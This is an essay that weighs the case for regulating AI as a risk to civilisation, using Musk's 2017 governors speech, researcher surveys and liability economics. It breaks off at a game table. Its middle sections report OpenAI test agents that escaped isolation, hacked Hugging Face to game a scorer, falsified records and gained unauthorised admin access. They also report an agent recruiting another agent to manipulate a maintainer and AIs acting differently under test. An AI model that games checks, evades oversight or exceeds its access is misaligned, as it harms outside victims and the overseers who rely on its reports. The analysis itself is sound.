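# Regulating AI as a Risk to Civilisation: The Case, the Threat of Manipulated Information, and the Objections of Delay and Cost

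## The 2017 warning and the terms of the debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things that otherwise require human thought, such as playing Go, writing text or planning a series of actions. Some people believe that AI could destroy civilisation, and that governments should therefore regulate it before any disaster happens. Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made this case to more than thirty US state governors on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the bipartisan National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island.

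Musk had voiced this worry before. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* notes that in 2014 he compared AI developers to people who summon demons they think they can control, and that in 2015 he signed a letter about the risk of an AI arms race. In Providence he also firmly asked for government intervention. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, found this out of character for a man sometimes associated with Silicon Valley's anti-regulation wing.

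### What Musk told the governors

Most of the hour-long interview was about cars, batteries and space travel. AI came up when the interviewer, Nevada governor Brian Sandoval, asked Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk more or less agreed that they would, but moved almost at once to a larger risk. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, he calls AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", which he says car crashes, plane crashes, bad food and faulty drugs never were.

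A faulty drug harms the people who take it, but society survives and can pass a law afterwards. Musk described this as the normal history of regulation: bad things happen, the public protests, the companies resist, and after many years an agency appears. People die in the meantime, but regulation does eventually arrive. AI would be different in kind if one failure could bring down society as a whole, because nobody would be left to regulate it. So Musk wanted government to be "proactive in regulation, instead of reactive".

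He did not expect companies to slow down voluntarily, because any that did so alone would be crushed by its rivals. The regulator he proposed would tell every company to pause, and would let them continue once it was convinced that this was safe. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees American aircraft makers. He thought hardly anyone would want to abolish that agency and trust manufacturers not to cut corners after a bad quarter.

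### The share-portfolio hypothetical

John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked what a group of political leaders should do about such a large problem. Musk told them to learn as much as possible. He pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which had beaten the world's best player when some had thought that was twenty years away. He considered "a deep intelligence in the network" the most dangerous thing, and the hardest to picture because it has no physical form. He said it could start a war with fake news, fake press releases and spoofed email accounts, which make a message seem to come from somebody else.

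Musk based his example on the 2014 shooting-down of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over Ukraine, which greatly raised tensions between Russia and the European Union. In it, an AI has the task of maximising the value of a share portfolio. It could do this by buying defence companies, betting against consumer companies, and causing a war. To start the war, it hacks into the server that sets the airline's routes, sends a passenger jet over a war zone, and then sends an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk called this purely hypothetical, saying, "I do not think this actually occurred."

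In GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting*, the portfolio is already heavy on defence stocks when the AI starts work. In the transcript, the AI picks those stocks as part of the plan, which is more disturbing because nobody stands to gain from a war at the outset. The portfolio's owner wanted a good return but stated that goal too simply.

The AI in this scenario needs a carelessly stated goal, access to other people's computers and the ability to deceive. It doesn't need to hate people or surpass them in every respect. The scenario is a slightly odd illustration of "the pen is mightier than the sword", because the first step is a hack and the only lie is one short message to a few armed men who have little time to check it. Musk's talk of fake news and press releases suggests a different mechanism, in which a whole public is misled until its government goes to war. Evidence about one mechanism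 (how far AI-written propaganda moves opinion, for instance) may be of very little use in judging the other.

### Governor Ducey's objection

Hickenlooper said afterwards that you could have heard a pin drop, KQED reported, but not every governor was persuaded. Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, told Musk he was surprised to hear him ask for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Ducey argued that people who had never encountered natural gas would want to ban it if they heard it described as a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, and would then have to go without it. He also asked what the rules would be, beyond an order to slow down.

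Musk proposed that the government set up an ordinary regulatory agency. The agency would first "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing, because the government had none at the time. Once it understood the situation, it would make rules to protect the public. Musk expected companies to complain and threaten to leave for China, but he did not believe the threats.

This answers about half of the objection. An agency that begins by gathering facts is not regulating in ignorance, and it would cost companies little until it made rules. But Musk had described a much stronger body to Sandoval a little earlier, one that could hold back every company until it was satisfied. A government could set up the fact-finding agency without agreeing to that. Musk also never gave Ducey an example of a rule. He seemed sure that the content of the rules would follow from the facts. He was also sure, before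 anyone had held an inquiry, that its findings would leave people "extremely afraid, as they should be".

Near the start of the session, Musk had given Ducey's side a good argument. "Regulations are immortal", he told the governors, and even those that made sense when they were new stay in force until somebody repeals them. He recalled early motoring rules that required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces in front of the car. He proposed reviewing old rules periodically and removing those that no longer serve a purpose. He did not connect this with AI, but rules that a government writes early, about a technology that is changing fast, are the most likely to become obsolete. Anyone who accepts Musk's case for acting early therefore has a reason to build in a review date as well.

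### What AI researchers replied

Responses came within days, and most were unfriendly. Many researchers thought Musk's warning was too early. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, that he had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers and most expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another fifty years. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, called Musk's fears legitimate but put the developments behind them 30 to 50 years away or more. Two days after the speech, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the people who give such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves" and so do not know how hard it is to build a working product. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes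 him and Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics, who said, "We will always be in charge of our technology." Musk had claimed exposure to the most advanced AI, and David Ha, a researcher at Google, replied that he had it too and was "not impressed at all", according to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*.

These were fair descriptions of the AI of 2017. Scharping mentioned that a program that excelled at chess would fail to describe a chair, but any chatbot can now describe one. The descriptions were weaker as reasons to delay regulation, even then, because a danger fifty years away justifies waiting only if preparing for it takes much less than fifty years. Only Brady's claim, if true, would rule out the risk at any date, and he seems to have offered it as an expression of confidence.

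Others complained that Musk was drawing attention away from harms already happening. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named jobs and weapons systems. Subbarao Kambhampati, the head of the main professional association for AI, regretted that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate. In Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots*, Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, found it "interesting" to hear about killer AI from a man whose company had made a self-driving car in which somebody died. This may be sound advice on where a legislature should spend its time, but it has no bearing on whether the larger danger exists.

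The critics disagreed about regulation. Etzioni wanted no new agency, and said that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Ford opposed immediate restrictions because the United States was competing with China. Walsh called Musk alarmist but agreed that governments should start regulating AI now. He had in mind the "stupid AI" of the day: biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, the loss of privacy, and the way the internet was distorting political debate.

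That last item is about as close as anybody came to Musk's own scenario. None of the researchers whom Scharping, Axios and Futurism quoted discussed a war that begins with forged information. They mostly responded to a claim about superintelligence, which the share-portfolio example does not require. François Chollet of Google came nearest to a useful test when he wrote that AI "makes a few existing threats worse" and that it was unclear whether it created new ones. Forged messages are much older than computers, so it matters a good deal how much worse AI makes them. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg argues against Elon Musk's view of artificial intelligence again* (2017) recorded an exchange the following week that did not help answer that question, in which Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" and Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject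 "limited".

### The terms

Musk used his words loosely, as people do on a stage. To assess what he said we need tighter ones.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. A war that killed millions of people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild. Musk also called AI "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization", which is a separate claim, since the biggest risk need not be existential.

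"Deep intelligence in the network" has no settled meaning, but two plainer terms can replace it. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, writing code or sending messages. *Networked AI systems* are AI systems connected to the internet, and often to each other, that can read, write and act there. The AI portfolio manager in Musk's example is both. A program that drafts a press release for a person to check and send is not an agent in this sense. The difference affects safety, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* notes that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

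*Disinformation* is false information spread on purpose. *Manipulation* is changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. A false tip about an enemy aircraft is both. A stream of genuine but frightening videos, chosen to make a viewer panic, is manipulation even though it contains no false statements, so a rule against falsehood alone would not cover it. Musk spoke of "manipulating information", but whether a war follows depends on how the information affects the people who receive it.

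*Proactive regulation* means rules that apply before harm occurs, as opposed to rules or lawsuits that follow it. These rules can be as light as requiring a company to tell the government what it is building, or as strict as a ban.

Since 2017, AI agents have begun to act on the internet for ordinary users. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested browsing agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agent products. Musk has meanwhile joined the race he described. His company xAI, now part of SpaceX, builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and released its flagship Grok 4.6 in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

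### Four separate claims

Musk presented his case as a single warning. It contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. **Scale.** AI poses an existential risk, unlike cars, aircraft, drugs or food.
2. **Timing.** The rules have to come before the harm, because rules that follow it will be too late.
3. **Route.** A networked AI system could start a war by manipulating information.
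4. **Feasibility.** Governments can find out enough about AI to write rules that work, without doing more damage than they prevent.

The third claim supports the first less than it may seem to. A war started by an AI would be terrible, but it would end civilisation only if civilisation could not recover from it, and Musk said nothing about that step. The second claim can hold without the first. A law passed after a war cannot undo it, so a government might want early rules because of the third claim alone, even if it thought talk of the end of civilisation absurd. The fourth claim has to hold in any case, because even a real danger does not justify regulation if no workable rule would reduce it.

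People have accepted one of these claims while rejecting another. Ford granted that the first was legitimate but rejected immediate regulation. Walsh thought the first alarmist but wanted rules at once, for other reasons. Musk himself has also separated the claims. In July 2026 he proposed that rival AI companies review each other's models for a week or two before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted government to act only if a company was failing to fix a security problem that had come to light. He still wanted a check before harm occurred, but he no longer trusted officials to carry it out. He doubted that anyone in government without deep technical knowledge could tell whether a model was fit for release.

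By September he had gone further, advising technology ministers of the G20 group of large economies to allow new technologies in principle and regulate when problems arise, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"*. He had told the governors that waiting for problems before regulating would be too late for AI. He has not withdrawn his claim about the scale of the risk. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that AI may be an existential threat to humanity, according to Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026).

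## Judging whether AI could end civilisation

Musk told the governors how AI could start a war, but not how it would end civilisation. Researchers who believe AI poses an existential risk usually base their argument on loss of control, where AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop them. The argument has four premises.

1. Capability: AI systems come to exceed humans at most strategic tasks, such as planning, research, negotiation and hacking.
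2. Goals: nobody can reliably set the goals of such systems, or check what those goals are.
3. Power: the systems gain the means to act on a large scale, because people hand it over or because the systems take it.
4. Correction: people do not notice the problem in time, or notice and cannot stop it.

The disaster happens only if all four premises hold, so its probability is the product of each premise's chance of holding given the ones before it. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance gets about 6%, while someone who gives each 80% gets about 41%. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Musk at 10 to 30%. A 10% chance for each premise gives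 0.01%, and reaching 99.9% requires near certainty about all four.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, defines the bad outcome as an AI takeover. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots", and that anybody trying to stop them would have about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but his definition does not require it. A takeover that left people alive and permanently powerless is not quite extinction or collapse, but most surveys count it together with extinction, so their figures cover a little more than existential risk in the strict sense.

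### Misuse and gradual handover

AI could also do enormous damage without any loss of control. A person could deliberately misuse an AI system, for instance by having it help design a pathogen. This risk does not depend on the premise about goals. An AI that reliably obeyed its user would remove the danger of a takeover, but it would also be useful to a terrorist.

In a gradual handover, companies and armies pass one decision after another to AI because their rivals are doing so, until nobody can take the decisions back. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and the AI does what it is told. No single step looks like a catastrophe, and each may be sensible for whoever takes it.

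Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses a list of four causes: malicious use, competitive races, failures within organisations, and "rogue AI". Musk's portfolio manager belongs under rogue AI, because it pursues a badly stated goal to an extreme. Evidence about one cause is often of little use in judging another. Good data on criminals using chatbots, for example, would barely strengthen or weaken the four premises.

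### Capability

In a November 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if the industry does not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything. Part of his reason was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

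Other specialists expect it later, though not always much later. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%. Even Erdil, who is more sceptical, puts it at around 20%, which is a substantial chance for a period of little more than two years. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040.

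There are decent reasons for doubt. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof and a system can practise on millions of problems, whereas a coup or a trade negotiation offers few chances to practise and no set way to score an attempt. Christiano replies that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still outcompete people in the outside world, but nobody has observed this. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he grants that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive at real work than their test results suggest.

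*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official summary of the research. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Because it synthesises published evidence, it cannot be more certain than that evidence, and it dates quickly. It describes rapid but uneven progress, with systems that solve advanced problems but fail at simpler ones. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that the report leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, plateau or accelerate. That is a fair position on this premise, which is not true yet but could become true within a few years.

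### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on the other premises comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, with reduced safeguards. AI agents in the test got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and said the company had quarantined the unreleased model, paused part of the training of its newest models and extended its monitoring.

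The agents obtained some private data and many credentials, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable", so the counts are approximate. OpenAI's own account matches the main story.

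The incident strongly supports the premise about goals, gives some support to the premises about power and correction, and gives hardly any to the premise about capability. The agents were expert hackers, but they got in each other's way and fundamentally misunderstood how the test would be scored.

### Goals

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, described the basic difficulty in November 2026 when he said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding outputs that score well, because they cannot write a goal into it as they would write a line of code. The resulting system tends to score well, which usually means doing what people intended. When a high score and the intended behaviour differ, the system may pursue the score, which researchers call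 reward hacking.

The agents in OpenAI's test, like Musk's imaginary portfolio manager, pursued success at their task in ways their makers did not intend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls this a "textbook-perfect example" of such behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Their efforts gained them nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade.

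Some agents left the message board alone, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT ordinarily uses. Developers clearly have a lot of influence over how their models behave, but nobody has reliably set a tendency that varies this much with the surrounding instructions.

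Checking an AI system's goals is also difficult. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not always predict what a system does afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, still lists verification and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as research topics.

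So the premise holds for today's methods, but it is less clear whether it will hold for later ones. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. Christiano told Patel that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will help find a better one in time, so the solution would depend partly on the technology it is meant to control.

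### Power

A system with the wrong goals can do serious harm only if it has enough power. OpenAI's agents acquired powers that nobody had given them, including administrator access to some of the company's research computers. They acquired more by working together than any of them could have alone.

An AI can also act through people. In his lecture, Christiano described a test of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. As Field retells it, an agent published malicious code as part of its task, and the software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent then set up a second one to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable. Christiano expects a more capable system to recruit human allies and to play people with conflicting aims off against each other. Manipulated information is therefore both a way for an AI to gain power and a possible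 cause of war. How much power it could gain this way depends on how well AI persuades people, which researchers have measured separately.

Still, administrator access to a few server clusters is far from control of a civilisation. The 700 agents ran on computers that OpenAI paid for and could switch off. Nothing they did suggests that they could have kept themselves running against the company's wishes, let alone run power stations or defeated an army. People who accept the argument usually reply that humans will gradually give AI systems control of laboratories, companies and weapons because the systems are useful, and that a takeover would start from there. That is plausible, but it depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Of the four premises, this one has the least direct evidence.

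### Correction

OpenAI had several chances to catch its agents earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the episode as a failure to act on several warnings. In late May, a team inside the company saw some of the agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the people handling a related security problem did not understand what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed. The company found out only after an alert on 19 July. OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company believes the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

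The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators, but humans rely on the same records.

On the other hand, people did stop the attack. Hugging Face detected it with the help of its own AI, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI began shutting down the tests three days later. The security specialist Cris Thomas blamed OpenAI, rather than the AI, for lowering the guardrails and carrying on after the warning signs. "Humans did that", he told Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI*. He is right about who was responsible, but this doesn't refute the premise, which is about whether people will notice and act, and here they noticed late. Marius Hobbhahn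 of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that society does not currently know how to build powerful agents fully safely.

Christiano gives two reasons why correction may become harder. A company that slowed down for safety could lose its models to thieves who would not slow down, and he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI resisting a shutdown could also spread confusion, until ordinary people could not tell whether the problem was the AI itself or a government or company abusing it. Only the second reason depends on assumptions about what future AI will want, though the AI would need only propaganda to cause the confusion.

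### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that this whole way of looking at AI is mistaken. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They call it a "normal technology", a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant. They offer the term as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

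The prediction relies on distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor count most advances in generative AI so far as inventions, and expect diffusion to take much longer because organisations change slowly. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

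Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with more power, and that one that took its instructions far too literally would fail early. On their account, Musk's hypothetical AI portfolio manager would have done something alarming with a small sum long before anyone gave it a fortune, so the disaster could happen only if its owners skipped every trial that businesses normally insist on.

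They followed the essay in September 2025 with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which clarifies the thesis more than it revises it. They present it as a worldview, opposed to a "superintelligence worldview", and observe that each can seem obviously true to those who hold it. They also found it strange that many readers had adopted their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, since one product should not change anyone's mind that much. This is admirably consistent, but it also means that one impressive product should not count for much against their view, and it is then hard to say what evidence would.

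Critics have been replying to the essay since it was published. *AI is not normal technology*, a response that came out about a year later, suggests that the essay has remained popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right, and there are better objections to it.

The diffusion argument concerns how quickly customers adopt AI, but AI companies use their own inventions first. OpenAI's agents broke into another company before the main model involved had any customers. Slow adoption by law firms therefore offers no protection against an accident inside an AI company. The argument from minor roles also assumes that good behaviour in a trial predicts good behaviour later. This is much less reliable for a system that can tell when it is being tested than for one that is merely incompetent, whose mistakes will show.

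Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that OpenAI's remedies after July were ordinary engineering: better isolation, more monitoring, and clearer rules about who may stop a test. Society has made other technologies safer in the same way, after accidents. The disagreement is about whether these remedies will keep pace with more capable systems. People have time to learn from accidents with a normal technology, but those who argue that AI poses an existential risk think one accident may be too large to learn from.

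### What surveys of researchers can show

The most quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently powerless. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0 to 70%.

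The 5% risk attributed to experts is the median of their opinions. They could not measure the risk, because they had no series of past civilisations to count. Their estimates vary very widely, and the mean is three times the median because a minority are extremely worried. A risk of 5% would call for quite different policies from a risk of 70%, and the median does not show that serious people hold both views.

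Who answers the question also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports asking a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer beforehand was around 50%. Those people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, but researchers also choose whether to answer a survey. About 20,000 were invited to the 2023 one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. That is a good answer to the complaint about wording, but it does not address the possibility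 that worried researchers were keener to take part.

A later survey seems at first to contradict the earlier one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and were invited to take part in the summer of 2024. The survey deliberately avoided probabilities and asked, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried people most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with about 11%, and misinformation third with about 9%. 87% thought that AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

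The two results are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about losing their job, which is more likely and would happen sooner. Another 4% of the answers went into a separate category, "alignment and control", which overlaps with the argument above. Grace and colleagues also found that 68.3% of their respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. The newer survey shows that most researchers are not preoccupied with existential risk, but it doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible, because it did not include a question about that.

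Not every AI researcher is an expert on whether AI could end civilisation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning specialists had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Both large surveys also predate the agents of 2026, so neither covers researchers' views of the Hugging Face incident.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than people's do. He thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written, including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Citing the models in support of the experts may therefore count the same opinions twice.

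The surveys do support a more modest claim, that half the people who answered the 2023 question saw at least a 5% chance that human control would end. A legislator therefore can't dismiss the worry as confined to cranks or present it as a consensus.

### What warnings can show

Hinton and Christiano went much further than the typical respondent when they spoke in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton admitted that for most of his career he had assumed that neural networks cleverer than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Christiano opened his lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he put at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more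 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% at full speed. These figures are roughly consistent, since a constant risk of 21% a year gives about a 50% chance over three years.

Hinton and Christiano are both worth listening to. Hinton's warning calls into question the value of his own life's work. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, so he probably sees more than outsiders do, though he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. But the precision of his numbers reflects his own judgment, not data, and he admitted that his view is not widely held. LeCun, whose reputation rests on the same kind of work as Hinton's, puts the risk near zero. An expert's warning is a good reason to examine the argument for each premise, but we shouldn't rely on the warning instead.

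### What quiet years can show

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe every year and that it carries practically none. A year without a catastrophe has a 90% probability if the first view is right and nearly 100% if the second is, so after one such year your confidence in the first view should fall only from 50% to about 47%. After three such years it should be about 42%, though most people would by then feel a good deal safer than that.

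Even this relies too heavily on the past, because it assumes that every year is a fair test. The argument for existential risk concerns systems that exceed humans at most strategic tasks, and none has existed yet. Decades of harmless chess programs provide almost no evidence about them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control in this sense, though they were improving in relevant ways. On that view, even those who fear the worst should have expected no catastrophe in 2025.

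A lack of recorded incidents may also mean that nobody was looking for them. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May 2026, and an alert exposed them on 19 July. For much of those 68 days, the company's leaders could have said in good faith that tests seemed to be going normally.

Years without an AI takeover are some evidence against forecasts of one, especially those that gave it a high probability. If someone now thinks Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of takeover is as likely to be right as an estimate of no risk, and developers continue at full speed until late 2029 without a takeover, that person should then give Christiano's estimate only a one in three chance of being right.

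## Judging whether the risk calls for regulation

A risk can be grave without being a reason to regulate. A supervolcano might end civilisation, but no law would make an eruption less likely. AI is different because people build it, and the danger depends partly on how carefully they do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. The case for regulation therefore has to show that developers would otherwise take too little care, and that the gentler options of market pressure, lawsuits after harm and companies' own promises would not make them take enough.

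### What the market leaves out

Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent harms to their customers. If a chatbot invents legal cases, for example, lawyers will stop paying for it. Companies have much less commercial reason to prevent harms to other people, which economists call externalities.

Musk described externalities to the governors in an answer about electric cars. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said that fossil fuels carry an "unpriced externality", the probable harm to the atmosphere and oceans, which drivers ignore because it is not in the price of petrol. He did not apply this idea to AI, but it fits cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was another company rather than OpenAI's own customers.

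Taking precautions also costs money. The Chinese journalist 刘晓洁 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI pays for all of this, but most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people who will never be its customers.

Amodei thinks competition can also reward safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives companies a real incentive, but only for practices that outsiders can see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. In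 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks a race between "unencumbered" companies for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm to others, because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. It also doesn't require officials to decide in advance what counts as safe. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation.

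The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The world's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would therefore save money by not buying a $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger completely.

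Those figures are invented, but harm far smaller than the end of civilisation could also cause the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By comparison, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion.

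Compensation would not work after a true catastrophe, because it requires living plaintiffs, a working legal system and money that still has value. The threat of a lawsuit also would not deter a company that expected to perish in the disaster. Amodei and Mowshowitz both conclude that liability should remain but cannot ensure safety on its own.

Irreversible harm also changes the best time to act. If a government can repair the damage from early accidents, it may do well to wait, learn from them and write better rules. If the harm is permanent, as extinction would be, the lesson may come too late. Waiting is then sensible only if a clear warning is likely to come first and leave enough time to respond. An unnecessary rule is easier to undo because a legislature can repeal it, although such rules tend to survive and people lose benefits in the meantime.

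### The race as a game

Musk told the governors that a company which slowed down alone would be crushed. A simple game shows why that could be true even of companies that would prefer to be careful. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to them.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
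| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

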